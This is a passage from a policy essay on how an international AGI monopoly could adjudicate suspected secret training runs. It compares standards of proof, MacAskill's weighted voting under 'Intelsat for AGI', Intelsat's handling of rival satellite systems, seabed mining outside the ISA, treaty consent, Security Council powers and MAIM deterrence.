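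An investigation that started early could plausibly end before the training did if the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even an investigation at the North Korean pace would be too slow. The judge would usually rule on a finished model, and other governments would have to find out where its copies had gone.

### How sure should the judge be?

Criminal courts in many countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts often require only that a claim be more likely true than not. In the invented example, an alarm that was right 14% of the time would meet neither standard, and one that was right 62% of the time would meet only the civil standard. A judge who relied on the second alarm alone would still be wrong in 38% of cases.

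Another way to set the standard is to compare the harm done by the two kinds of error. Let *C* be the harm of condemning an innocent state and *M* the harm of missing a guilty one. Condemning the state does less expected harm if the probability of guilt is above *C* ÷ (*C* + *M*). If missing a secret project is ten times worse than condemning an innocent state, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so the alarm that implies a 14% probability of guilt is enough. The members would then condemn about six innocent states for every guilty one. Someone who thinks an unauthorised AGI could kill everybody would set the threshold even lower.

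Parshall uses a standard result from inspection theory that a rational state cheats if its chance of being caught is below *gain* ÷ (*gain* + *penalty*). If the gain is nine times the penalty, inspectors need at least a 90% chance of catching a cheating state to deter it. The formula assumes that honest states go unpunished, so it can easily underestimate the harm from false findings. A state that expects punishment whether or not it cheats has much less reason to comply.

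False findings could also make the joint project less careful. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that they had rushed largely because of mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. A joint project that wrongly believed it had a rival might end a safety pause early, losing one of the main benefits of a monopoly.

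It makes more sense to require greater certainty for harsher measures. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence, from requesting clarification, through closer investigation and more intrusive checks, to a temporary shutdown and partial penalties. A 14% chance of guilt is high enough to justify asking questions, and probably sending inspectors, but far too low to justify cutting off a country's supply of chips.

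Scher and colleagues do not clearly separate the standard of evidence for inspections from the standard for protective actions, which can include military strikes. Their treaty allows inspections on "credible information" and protective actions on "credible evidence". Bombing a data centre should require much stronger evidence than asking to inspect it. The treaty calls protective actions a last resort and requires them to be necessary and proportionate, but a state could act before any finding, and the council would review the action afterwards.

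The burden of proof could depend on what is in dispute. Baker and colleagues call the party under inspection the "Prover", because it has to show that it complied. That burden is fair for a declared data centre whose owner agreed to keep records. The judge in the test case could find that the owner had broken the record-keeping rules without deciding what happened during the missing four months. If the owner also refused to admit inspectors, the judge could reasonably hold the refusal against it. But a state accused of hiding a data centre cannot prove that none exists on its territory, so the accuser should have to produce evidence of one.

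### Evidence the accused cannot see

The earliest evidence would often come from the spies and satellites of a few governments. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China each run an independent verification effort and receive everything the treaty's technical body collects. The proposed agreement does not oblige either country to share everything its own agencies find.

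Governments that share intelligence often forbid the recipient to pass it on without permission. A judge might therefore see the claim that a data centre had trained a forbidden model, but not the evidence for it. If that evidence were an intercepted call in which an engineer was discussing a weather model, the accused would have no chance to point out the mistake.

Governments sometimes release enough intelligence for others to judge a suspicion. In 1993 the United States allowed the IAEA to show its board satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. In 2003 the American and British governments justified the invasion of Iraq partly with intelligence about weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

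A reasonable rule would allow secret intelligence to start an investigation but not to decide it. A tip could give inspectors an address, but the finding would depend on what they saw there. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. That judge could read the secret file before inspectors entered. If an inspection was impossible, the court could let a security-cleared lawyer see the file and challenge it for the accused, as some national courts do. This would be a much weaker defence than letting the accused see the evidence, because the lawyer often could not ask them about it.

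### Measures before a finding

A 29-day training run leaves no time for a full hearing, so the judge would need the power to issue provisional orders. These could require the owner to preserve all its records and accept inspectors on site immediately, which would do little harm if the owner was innocent.

The judge could also make training difficult without closing the data centre. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, according to Scher and colleagues. Inspectors could slow the connections between servers for a month while the chatbots kept running. They would first need to check that this would still hinder newer training methods.

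A complete shutdown would be more certain but far more expensive. If an H100 earns $2 an hour, a figure Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, turning off a hundred thousand of them for 30 days would cost $144 million. And the shutdown would stop only the chips that inspectors knew about. A judge could limit the damage by giving the shutdown an end date, requiring new evidence to extend it, and awarding compensation if the owner turned out to be innocent.

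### The project as expert witness

Under a monopoly, the joint project would employ most of the people with recent experience of frontier training runs, so its staff would be the best at recognising one in a power trace or a partly deleted log. The project's models could also search millions of lines of a suspect's code. Scher suggests that an AI reviewer could report only findings relevant to compliance, which would help protect the owner's secrets. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that a government-led project have its own intelligence division to follow Chinese AI development through electricity data, chip smuggling, and lists of important companies and researchers.

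The project would also have an interest in finding a rival. A rival would help it justify a larger budget, more secrecy or faster work, and finding that the rival had broken the rules could remove a competitor. This interest could bias which data centres its staff examined and which innocent explanations they tested, even if they believed they were being objective. Outside experts would struggle to correct them, because the monopoly would stop those experts from training frontier models.

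Inspectors could reduce this dependence by asking the project for its detection tools and data instead of its conclusions. They could then test the tools themselves on recordings of known training runs and known lawful work, and count the false alarms.

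## Should the project judge its suspected rivals?

Under MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI, the joint project would judge its own suspected rivals. MacAskill's draft treaty, published with Forethought, lists the good standing of non-members and the enforcement of the project's agreements among its "major decisions". The countries that own the project would vote on these decisions in proportion to their shares, and no separate body would establish the facts first. None of the other monopoly designs is as specific about who would vote on a rival and how much each vote would count.

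MacAskill gives two versions of the voting rule. In the main text, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). In the draft treaty, it needs only two-thirds of the votes. The main text's examples of major decisions are choosing the goals developers give the AI, releasing model weights and deploying models. Ruling on a rival is not among them, so under the main text it might need only a simple majority.

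### How the votes would fall

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would receive a reserved 10%, and later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could also buy shares, but only non-voting ones.

If other countries can vote with *B* percentage points of the shares, the American share of the vote is 52 ÷ (52 + *B*), which is at least two-thirds when *B* is 26 or less. The other founders account for 15 of those 26 points, so the United States could decide alone until later members had bought more than 11 points.

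The reserved 10% could change this, but MacAskill leaves open whether it carries votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members have none. But it also distributes votes in proportion to equity and denies votes only to companies and individuals. If the reserved shares carry votes, the United States would lose its power to decide alone once later members bought more than one percentage point.

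| Shares that vote | American share of the vote | Can the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' shares only | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders' and reserved shares | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders' shares, plus all 23% sold to countries | 57.8% | No |
| All shares, with all 23% sold to countries | 52% | No |

In every row the United States could also block a finding, because the other countries cannot reach two-thirds without it. Together, they could block one only after the United States had lost its power to decide alone.

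Selling shares to companies would not weaken the American position, since those shares carry no votes. If companies bought all 23%, the United States would permanently keep at least 67.5% of the votes. Excluding a willing country from membership is another major decision, so while the United States held two-thirds of the votes, it could also reject a country whose purchase would end its control.

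The same voters would also write the rule they applied. The draft treaty lets the project change the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and does not list this among the major decisions. With a simple majority, the United States could apparently lower the limit by itself and then, in the early years, decide by itself who had crossed it.

The main text's version is much stricter, because the United States would need five other founders to agree. The original Intelsat of 1964 was stricter too, although it gave the United States even more votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the initial American share at 60.1%. Important decisions needed a further 12.5 percentage points from other members, so the United States could never make them alone.

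### Intelsat's rule on competitors

Intelsat also had to judge its own competitors. The United States originally wanted a single global satellite system. When governments negotiated a permanent agreement between 1969 and 1971, the United States asked members to promise not to set up or use any other system for international public communications. France led a group of countries that wanted to be free to build regional systems (Schwartz, 1986, *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*).

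The compromise became Article XIV(d) of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971). A member that planned separate satellites for international public services had to consult Intelsat first, to prevent technical interference and avoid "significant economic harm to the global system". The rule also applied to companies within a member's jurisdiction.

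Intelsat's review of rival systems did not apply to satellites used solely for national security, or to countries outside Intelsat. The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971 without needing anyone's approval. Intelsat considered Intersputnik only when Algeria, an Intelsat member, wanted to use the Soviet satellites. An AGI monopoly with the same two exceptions would not cover the projects that most worry its proponents.

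A consultation began with Intelsat's Director General, who ran its staff and estimated how much traffic the new satellites would take from Intelsat. The applicant had to show that the harm would not be significant. The Board of Governors then advised the Assembly of Parties, which had six months to issue its findings as a recommendation.

On Intelsat's Board, a governor's share of the vote depended on how much the members they represented used the satellites, up to 40%. In the Assembly, every country had one vote, and a finding needed two-thirds of those present and voting. By 1991, the United States had one Assembly vote out of 121. MacAskill's draft treaty uses weighted votes for the whole decision, so it omits the Assembly's equal vote, the part of Intelsat's procedure that did most to limit American influence over findings.

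All these voters had an interest in the outcome. Members owned Intelsat and shared its revenue, so a competitor that took traffic away could cost them money. Hadar (1991) acknowledges in *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements* that this seems contrary to the legal principle that nobody should judge their own case. Hadar says governments accepted this arrangement because they wanted to cooperate.

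### One adverse finding in 460

Intelsat was a lenient judge. By Hadar's count, it considered 460 satellite networks under Article XIV(d) up to 1990, including 179 in 1989, and made an adverse finding on only one of the 460.

Intelsat approved some competitors that could cost it substantial revenue. In 1987 its staff estimated that ASTRA, a television satellite system from Luxembourg, could cost it 3.1% of its projected revenue between 1989 and 1993, including 26.6% of its projected revenue from television services. The Director General still judged the harm insignificant. Together with the systems Intelsat had already approved, ASTRA could cost it 6.7% of its revenue, but an earlier Intelsat study had suggested that a combined loss of less than 5% to 10% would be hard to call significant.

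The exception was Orion, a private system that would link North America and Western Europe. In 1989 the Board found that Orion would cause significant economic harm, even though its backers had promised not to connect it to the public telephone network. The United States and Britain, which had applied on Orion's behalf, disputed the finding. The American government argued that Orion would increase demand for satellite services, and the British government argued that Intelsat was thinking too narrowly about its own revenue. Hadar concludes that there was no negative finding at all, which contradicts the earlier count. Hadar may have concluded this because the Board was only advising the Assembly.

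The Board responded mainly by promising new business policies to help Intelsat compete. The OECD later listed Orion among existing private satellite systems, so the finding evidently did not stop Orion.

Intelsat's record suggests that a monopoly's owners don't always rule against competitors. But the applicants had advantages that a suspected AGI developer would lack. They were members with votes, and a government that rejected its neighbour's satellites could expect the neighbour to reject its own. They also came forward voluntarily, and anyone with a more harmful plan may never have applied. An unauthorised AGI project would probably be secret, and might be in a country with few votes or none. Its judges would have less reason to fear setting a precedent that other countries could use against them.

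### How the rule lost its force

Schwartz reports that Intelsat, the United States and the companies hoping to compete all agreed that an adverse finding was not binding. A member had to consult in good faith, but could then go ahead. The United States had originally wanted the Board's decisions on separate systems to be binding. But by the mid-1980s, when several American companies hoped to launch their own satellites, it had indicated that it would not be bound by an adverse finding if it thought it had met its obligations.

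Intelsat's 1971 agreement did contain stronger measures. Disputes could go to three arbitrators, whose decision was binding, and the Assembly could expel a member that had broken its obligations. Schwartz thought the United States was unlikely to be expelled, because expelling it would have disrupted world communications and damaged Intelsat.

Members had also never agreed on what "significant" meant. The negotiators had chosen the word as a compromise between "substantial" and "any", according to a 1985 order of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator. In extracts from the order published by JAXA, Japan's space agency, the FCC itself defined harm as significant only if Intelsat could no longer expect to pay its investors as much as they could earn without taking any risk. Suppose that similar businesses paid investors 10% a year and a risk-free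 investment paid 6%. Under that definition, competitors could have pushed Intelsat's return down from 10% to 7% without causing significant harm.

In November 1984, President Reagan decided that the national interest required satellite systems separate from Intelsat. The FCC barred these systems from connecting to the public telephone network, to protect Intelsat's main source of revenue. According to JAXA, the FCC then conditionally approved three of the applications. The companies still needed a foreign partner and a consultation with Intelsat, but the United States, Intelsat's most powerful member, had already decided what would count as an offence and concluded that its own companies would not commit it.

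Intelsat also gradually relaxed the rule. From 1987 the Assembly let the Board and the Director General approve some routine cases. In 1990 it decided that a system with no connection to the public telephone network would normally need no economic assessment if it had fewer than 30 standard transponders, the units on a satellite that receive and relay signals. Australia proposed dropping the economic test altogether, arguing that consultation could at best slow competitors down.

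*47 USC 763a*, part of an American law on privatising Intelsat, prohibited using technical coordination to impair competition and required it to take place outside Article XIV(d). Governments privatised Intelsat in 2001. Forethought attributes this largely to competition and the end of the Cold War, since the Cold War had been much of the reason the United States supported the organisation.

The technical part of the rule worked better than the economic part. Hadar notes that members generally complied with Intelsat's technical conditions. They had a reason to comply whatever the legal status of a finding, because interference would have spoiled their own signals too. For example, Indonesia cooperated when Intelsat worried that Indonesia's Palapa-A satellites would interfere with its own. A government that expects AGI to give it a decisive advantage would have no such reason to obey, so an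 adverse finding would have to carry penalties, and the judge's impartiality matters more as those penalties become more severe.

### Expertise, speed and secrecy

Letting the project judge its rivals would still have practical advantages. The project's experts could start work immediately, without waiting for another organisation to recruit specialists.

The project could also decide quickly, since a single government with two-thirds of the votes could settle a case in an afternoon. Intelsat's six-month review period began only after an applicant had supplied the necessary information, and there was no deadline for that stage. Even if the review began immediately, a 290-day training run that started at the same time would be about 63% complete when the six months ended. MacAskill gives speed as one reason for letting the United States settle most questions, although the main text of the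 proposal deliberately limits US power over the most important ones.

Secrets are easier to keep when fewer governments take part. The five English-speaking founders already share intelligence through Five Eyes, so they could discuss an intercepted message without showing it to anyone new. But the main text's rule requires six founders to agree, so they would also need at least one of Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States would have to show that government some evidence or ask for its trust.

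Another advantage of letting the project judge is that its founders would probably be more willing to enforce a finding they had made themselves. They would have to carry out much of the punishment, and a trade ban would have little effect if the founders that matter to the chip supply chain ignored it. If an outside court condemned a country and the Dutch government disagreed, Dutch companies might continue to sell that country chipmaking equipment.

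These advantages matter most in the first few days, when the project may need to stop a shipment of chips before anyone has examined the evidence properly. They matter much less for a final ruling, because by then the staff could have given their measurements to someone else and the governments could have decided how much intelligence to release.

### The project's stake in the verdict

Under MacAskill's draft treaty, members would receive profits in proportion to their investment. If a rival reduced the project's profits by $10 billion a year, the United States would lose about $5.2 billion and the other founders about $1.5 billion between them. A finding against the rival would cut its country off from AI-related trade, and the project might then recover the lost profits. Judges in most national courts could not hear a case in which they had such a large financial interest.

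Countries in good standing would also have an interest, because they would share a fixed 10% of the equity, half of it distributed by population. If a country with a sixth of the eligible population lost its good standing, every other country's population-based share would rise by a fifth. The others would therefore have a small financial reason to vote for its removal, if they had votes.

Beliefs can bias a government's judgment, as money can. A government that believes only the project can develop AGI safely may sincerely see every competitor as dangerous and read ambiguous evidence that way. Bias could also favour the accused. The United States might overlook a violation by a country whose military bases it needed, and under the draft treaty it could always block a finding against that country.

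Letting the project judge its suspected rivals could even make the evidence worse. Inspectors might need to see a company's code, customer data and training methods. An innocent company would have good commercial reasons to keep these from the owners of the project, its largest competitor, but the project could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of guilt. A company would have less to fear from inspectors who worked for a separate organisation and could not pass on what they learned.

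Finally, other governments might not believe a correct finding. If the project accused a country of training a forbidden model, that country could reply that the United States was protecting its profits. Governments that wanted to keep trading with the accused country could then cite that reply to justify doing so.

### The same data centre before other judges

The invented data centre with 100,000 chips and four months of missing records can show how other arrangements would work. Suppose its chatbots are cheaper than the project's and have taken many of the project's customers. American intelligence has intercepted a message in which one of the data centre's engineers mentions "the big run". Germany, one of the founders, depends on gas from the country hosting the data centre. Under the draft treaty's rule, the United States could initially convict that country based on the message alone.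 It could also drop the case in return for a trade deal.

An agency independent of the project would inspect the site and publish a finding on whether a forbidden run took place. A council of governments would then choose the penalty, much as in CIGI's protocol. Germany could vote against a trade ban because it needed gas, without claiming to believe the explanation about chatbots.

This works only if the council can neither amend the finding nor punish the agency for an unwelcome one, for example by cutting its budget or replacing its director. The agency can still be biased towards finding guilt, since catching violators is the most obvious way to justify its existence. But unlike the project, it would not earn more money if the data centre closed, which makes it a considerably better judge.

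**An independent panel of experts** might quickly settle one of the most important technical questions in the case. In 120 days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ useful operations, which is well below MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. The same number of newer B200s using 8-bit arithmetic could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁷. If the panel established that the building contained only H100s, and the surviving records showed no training before or after the gap, it could rule out a completed run above the limit at that site without knowing what "the big run" meant.

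If the building contained B200 chips, the panel would know only that a violation was possible. Engineers have no special ability to judge whether an intercepted message is authentic, or whether a government knew what a company was doing. Those questions require someone who can hear witnesses and weigh conflicting accounts.

It would also be difficult to find experts without ties to the project. Retired staff, chip designers and academic researchers could serve, but some might hope to work for the project later. Barring them from working or consulting for it for several years after a case would help, though it would discourage good candidates.

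MacAskill's draft treaty provides for an expert committee to recognise AGI. With a small change to the text, that committee could also judge suspected training runs. Its members could be appointed in the way Intelsat chose its arbitrators. Each side named one, and the president came from a pool of legal experts whom the Assembly had selected. In a dispute over a data centre, the suspect country and the project could each name an engineer, and a third could come from a pool that neither controlled.

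A court would be the best place to test the intercepted message. The country's lawyers could argue that "the big run" was a marathon or a large order from a customer, and the judges would have to explain in writing why they believed one account. If the reasons were published, other governments could see whether the decision depended on evidence or on the accused country's unpopularity.

A court may be too slow, because a training run could finish before the judges had agreed on a timetable. They would also need technical advice, and independent experts would again be hard to find. A country that had never accepted the court's authority might refuse to appear. A court therefore seems better suited to reviewing a finding than to making the first one. It could still order the return of lost benefits if the accusation turned out to be wrong.

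**Recusal and double majorities within the project.** The simplest reform would keep the decision inside the project but change who could vote. Countries with a financial interest in the project could stand aside, as judges with a financial interest in a case normally do in national courts. But this would leave hardly anyone to vote, because even non-members in good standing would receive a share of the project's profits.

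The United States alone could recuse itself, which would remove the largest conflict of interest and let the other eight founders decide. But they would still depend heavily on American intelligence and might find it hard to impose a trade ban that the United States opposed. Recusal makes more sense for individuals. Employees of the companies that build the project's models could supply measurements, but should not draft the finding or advise governments on how to vote.

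The main text's double majority would prevent the United States from convicting the country alone. In the data centre case, the United States would need the support of five other founders. Any four of the other founders could block the finding, so Germany would need three allies. This would reduce the risk of a conviction on weak evidence, but it would also help countries with commercial ties to the accused protect it. The United States would keep its own power to block a finding.

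Intelsat's Board could overcome such a block because it could take a decision if all but three governors agreed, however many votes those three held. It also limited each governor to 40% of the votes. Under the same all-but-three rule, six members of a board of nine founders could make a finding over American objections. Of the changes to the project's own voting rules, this one would do most to stop the United States from shielding a friendly country.

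Requiring more votes protects against the private motives of one government, but none of these voting rules removes the interest that all the founders share. Six of them could agree to convict an innocent country because each would profit from the loss of a competitor, or because all of them overestimated the danger.

These bodies would probably work better together than any one of them would alone. The project's governors could order a short suspension of chip sales to the suspect country while the agency inspected the data centre. The suspension would end automatically after, say, 30 days unless the agency found a violation. The expert panel would decide any technical dispute. The governors could then choose the penalty but not change the finding, and the country could challenge it in court. Germany or the United States could still try to spare the country, but would have to argue openly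 for leniency rather than declare that nothing had happened.

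## Can a state that never joined be found in breach?

Suppose the country hosting the suspicious data centre never signed any agreement on AGI. Even if inspectors proved that its government had used 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model, twice the limit under Intelsat for AGI, the country would have broken no promise. The general rule, set out in Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is that a treaty creates no obligations for a country that has not consented to it. The rule is also customary law, so it covers countries such as the United States that never ratified the Vienna Convention.

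A state can accept one obligation from a treaty without joining it, but Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires it to do so expressly and in writing. If a government agreed in writing to stay below the limit, a later run above it could be a breach. Staying below the limit for ten years without such an agreement would not count as accepting the obligation.

Whether there is a breach affects how other governments may respond. A country injured by a breach can take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending its own treaty obligations towards the country responsible. If an outsider has not breached any obligation, the project's members can use only measures that would be lawful anyway. They could stop selling it chips if no trade agreement prohibited this, but they could not seize chips it had already bought.

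States that never joined must still obey customary law, which develops when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. No state has left AGI to a single project for that reason, so no custom supports the monopoly. Custom might still impose a narrower duty. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that a country mining the international seabed outside the Law of the Sea treaty still has customary duties to prevent pollution, act with due diligence and assess the environmental impact first. By analogy, a country that trained a dangerous model without testing it might breach a duty to avoid serious harm abroad. The charge would be carelessness, so a country that trained the same model carefully would have a good defence, even though it had damaged the monopoly just as much.

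The accuser would also need a court that could hear the case. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain has a standing declaration accepting it.

### Mining outside the Seabed Authority

A dispute over the deep seabed is now testing what an international monopoly can do about a powerful outsider. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls all mining in the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The Authority has 172 member states and a few other members, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The United States is not a member, and a 1980 US law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international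 waters.

In March 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that its American subsidiary would apply under that law. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. In April President Trump ordered federal agencies to facilitate such mining, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) recounts. The company asked NOAA for many of the same areas where its other subsidiaries already held exploration contracts from the Authority, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). About 80,000 square kilometres of the areas in applications to the United States overlap with seabed reserved for the Authority's own mining arm.

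Carvalho's warning was an accusation, which the Authority has not turned into a finding. The treaty's ban on appropriating the seabed applies to the United States only if it has become customary law. The International Seabed Authority's *Consideration of a request for an advisory opinion* (2026), Carvalho's own note to members, concedes that no international tribunal has explicitly declared this. The note proposed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, whether the ban is customary law and how far members must go in refusing to recognise an outsider's rights to minerals it had mined. Because that duty would fall on the members, they could apply it without the outsider's consent.

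The members did not send the questions. They had just reaffirmed their support for the Authority's exclusive mandate, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 31 July 2026* (2026) reported that they were far from consensus on the request. They left it to Malta to coordinate a compilation of their views, which will contain no recommendation.

The Authority's Council, its 36-member policymaking body, has instead pursued the companies, which consented to its rules when they signed their contracts. In July 2025 it requested information from contractors at risk of breaking those rules. Bloomberg Law's *Seabed Regulators to Question Mining Firms Seeking US Licenses* (2025) called this an oblique reference to The Metals Company. In March 2026 the Authority's technical commission sent questions to Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the company. The subsidiary asked the commission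 to clarify the questions and their legal basis, and the chair replied that the commission was not in session. In June the subsidiary sued, as did a sister company sponsored by Tonga.

On 18 July the Chamber declined to suspend the inquiry, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). But the Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its questions well enough for the company to answer them. Two days later the Council extended the same subsidiary's exploration contract by five years, according to the Pacific news agency PINA. Many members wanted to keep the extension separate from the inquiry, and several stressed that approving it would not prejudge the inquiry's findings.

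The International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (2026) requires the contractors to answer by the end of the second part of the Authority's next annual session. If that session follows the usual calendar, the deadline will fall in July 2027, two years after the Council first asked. Two consecutive 290-day training runs would fit into those two years. If the Authority then finds a breach, it could suspend or terminate the contracts, a lawyer for a coalition of campaign groups told RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster. That would be a legal finding against two subsidiaries, but it would not decide whether the United States was in breach.

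In July 2026 the United States told the Council that it had only announced the receipt of applications, without approving any. NOAA later certified the company's exploration application, and two conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Their case relied on the procedures in the American law, so they could win without any ruling on the Authority's monopoly. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* reported that by October the American claims covered an area comparable to all the Authority's licences. In November the company was still waiting for its licence and mining permit and expected a decision by mid-December, according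 to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

The Authority needed no satellites or informants to establish the facts of this case, because the company published its plans and nobody disputes which part of the seabed it wants. Yet twenty months after the announcement, the Authority has still made no finding against anyone. A secret training run would be harder to judge, because the facts would be disputed as well as the law.

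An AGI project could copy the Authority's method where a non-member state depends on companies from member countries. A Dutch firm that serviced that state's chip factories would have a lot to lose if the Dutch government found it in breach. The method would achieve little against a state that used its own chips and engineers.

### Good standing instead of breach

Intelsat for AGI would avoid the consent problem by giving benefits only to countries in good standing, since the project's members can withdraw benefits even from a country that never promised them anything. MAGIC's export controls work on the same principle, but they apply to every country that refuses to sign, regardless of how it behaves.

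Under Forethought's draft treaty, a country in good standing must "verifiably" not have tried to train a model above the limit without permission. The word "verifiably" puts the burden of proof on the country. If four months of records were missing and nobody could establish what had happened, a court would have to acquit the data centre's owner of illegal training. The owner's country could still fail the good-standing test because it could not show that no one had made an attempt.

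Most countries could pass easily. Satellites can reliably find data centres with 10,000 H100s or more, and a site of that size would need about eight years to reach the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. If images of a small country showed nothing larger, the remaining risk would be a training run spread over several hidden sites, and few small countries have enough chips for that. But a country with three million H100s could reach the limit in 96 days using a tenth of them. To rule that out, it would have to open nearly all its large data centres to inspection. The burden would therefore be heaviest for the countries most able to build a rival, which makes sense for safety. However, such a country's government might well refuse to show its data centres to a project in which the United States holds most of the votes.

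Forethought describes the test for good standing in two ways that would have different legal effects. In the main text, countries are in good standing if they agree to stop training frontier models. If that agreement were in writing, breaking it could be a breach in the ordinary sense. The draft treaty requires only certain conduct, not an agreement, so a country that failed the test would lose its status without having broken the law. A country can also lose its standing through a cyberattack or "other aggressive action" against a member. Unless the members published their reasons, other governments could not tell whether a country had lost its standing for training a forbidden model or for a cyberattack.

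The draft treaty would also withdraw the members' promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. This is less threatening legally than it looks, because the UN Charter already forbids members to attack other countries, and they cannot escape that obligation by declaring a country ineligible for benefits.

The trade ban is easier to defend legally. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that a state can stop trading with another when it likes, unless a treaty or some other specific obligation prevents it. Most countries have such treaty obligations as members of the World Trade Organization. A country that lost its standing could complain there, and the project's members would presumably rely on the exception for essential security interests. If that defense failed, the only formal finding of a breach would be against the project's members.

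The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a similar test. Its parties restricted trade in those chemicals with outsiders, but could exempt an outsider if it submitted supporting data and they determined that it fully complied with the controls. Every UN member eventually joined, but they had little to gain from staying out because companies were developing substitutes for the chemicals. A government that expected AGI to make it the world's strongest power would have much more to gain.

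The lost profits would hardly deter such a government. If the project earned $100 billion a year, the 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing would yield $10 billion. A country with a fifth of the eligible population would receive $1 billion from the population-based half, plus a small equal share of the rest. The trade ban could hurt far more because it covers AI-generated products as well as chips. If AI eventually helped to make most goods, the ban could become nearly a full embargo. The members would also lose that trade, and some might depend on it.

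Nuclear exports show how a large outsider can weaken such a policy. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. The Nuclear Suppliers Group normally required a customer like India to accept inspections at all its nuclear sites. In 2008 it exempted India, which had agreed to inspections of its civilian reactors but kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. An AGI project might strike a similar bargain with a major power whose market it wanted. MacAskill seems to put more hope in persuasion. He would invite China to join, and he leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make China more likely to accept.

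### Orders from the Security Council

Nearly every country belongs to the UN, and under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council could therefore impose new obligations on a member that had rejected every treaty on AGI.

Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in 2004, is the closest model. It forbids states to help non-state groups acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to pass and enforce laws against such groups acquiring them. An AI version could require all governments to stop companies from training models above a set limit. It would cover a data centre owned by a private company, but not a ministry that trained its own model, unless the Council extended the rule to governments. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 mostly reviews governments' reports and helps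 them comply, and it does not investigate or prosecute alleged violations. Copying this arrangement would therefore create a rule for every state but no body to decide whether a state had broken it.

The Council can also give orders to a single country. It only has to find a threat to international peace, not that the country broke any law. In the test case, the first forbidden run could be a threat without being illegal. If the Council then ordered the country to stop and it started another run, the second run would breach the UN Charter. A Council order would also prevail over the members' trade agreements, which would end the complaint at the World Trade Organization.

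North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council then ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons and imposed sanctions, but North Korea still has the weapons. India and Pakistan had never joined the treaty. When both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Council condemned the tests and demanded that the two countries stop testing, but it imposed no sanctions.

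None of this would work against the United States or China, because either could veto a Security Council order against itself. Permanent members must abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of their own disputes, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The same training run could therefore be unlawful in India and lawful in China. Forethought says one advantage of a coalition over a UN-led project is that it would be less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council. But the coalition would still face that stalemate if it wanted to bind a permanent member that had stayed out.

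The Council's permanent members would agree more easily on a rule that mostly restrained others. They accepted Resolution 1540 partly because it did not restrict their own arsenals, and they might accept an AI rule on similar terms. Such a rule could be useful against private developers and smaller states, but the countries most likely to build AGI would have exempted themselves.

### Each state as its own judge

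The remaining route is deterrence, which requires neither a treaty nor a vote. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that no major power would let a rival's lead in AI become a threat to its own survival. It would spy on the rival's projects and sabotage any that looked like a bid for dominance. It might begin with a cyberattack on a training run and, if that failed, eventually bomb the data centre. If every government expects this, none should think an all-out race worth starting.

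Membership makes no difference under MAIM, because nobody claims that the target has broken an agreement. One government makes the accusation and may never publish its evidence. MAIM also has no equivalent of the 10²⁷ FLOP limit, so the target can't know in advance what it may do unless the governments concerned communicate their own thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues want those governments to communicate how they would escalate, so that none mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war.

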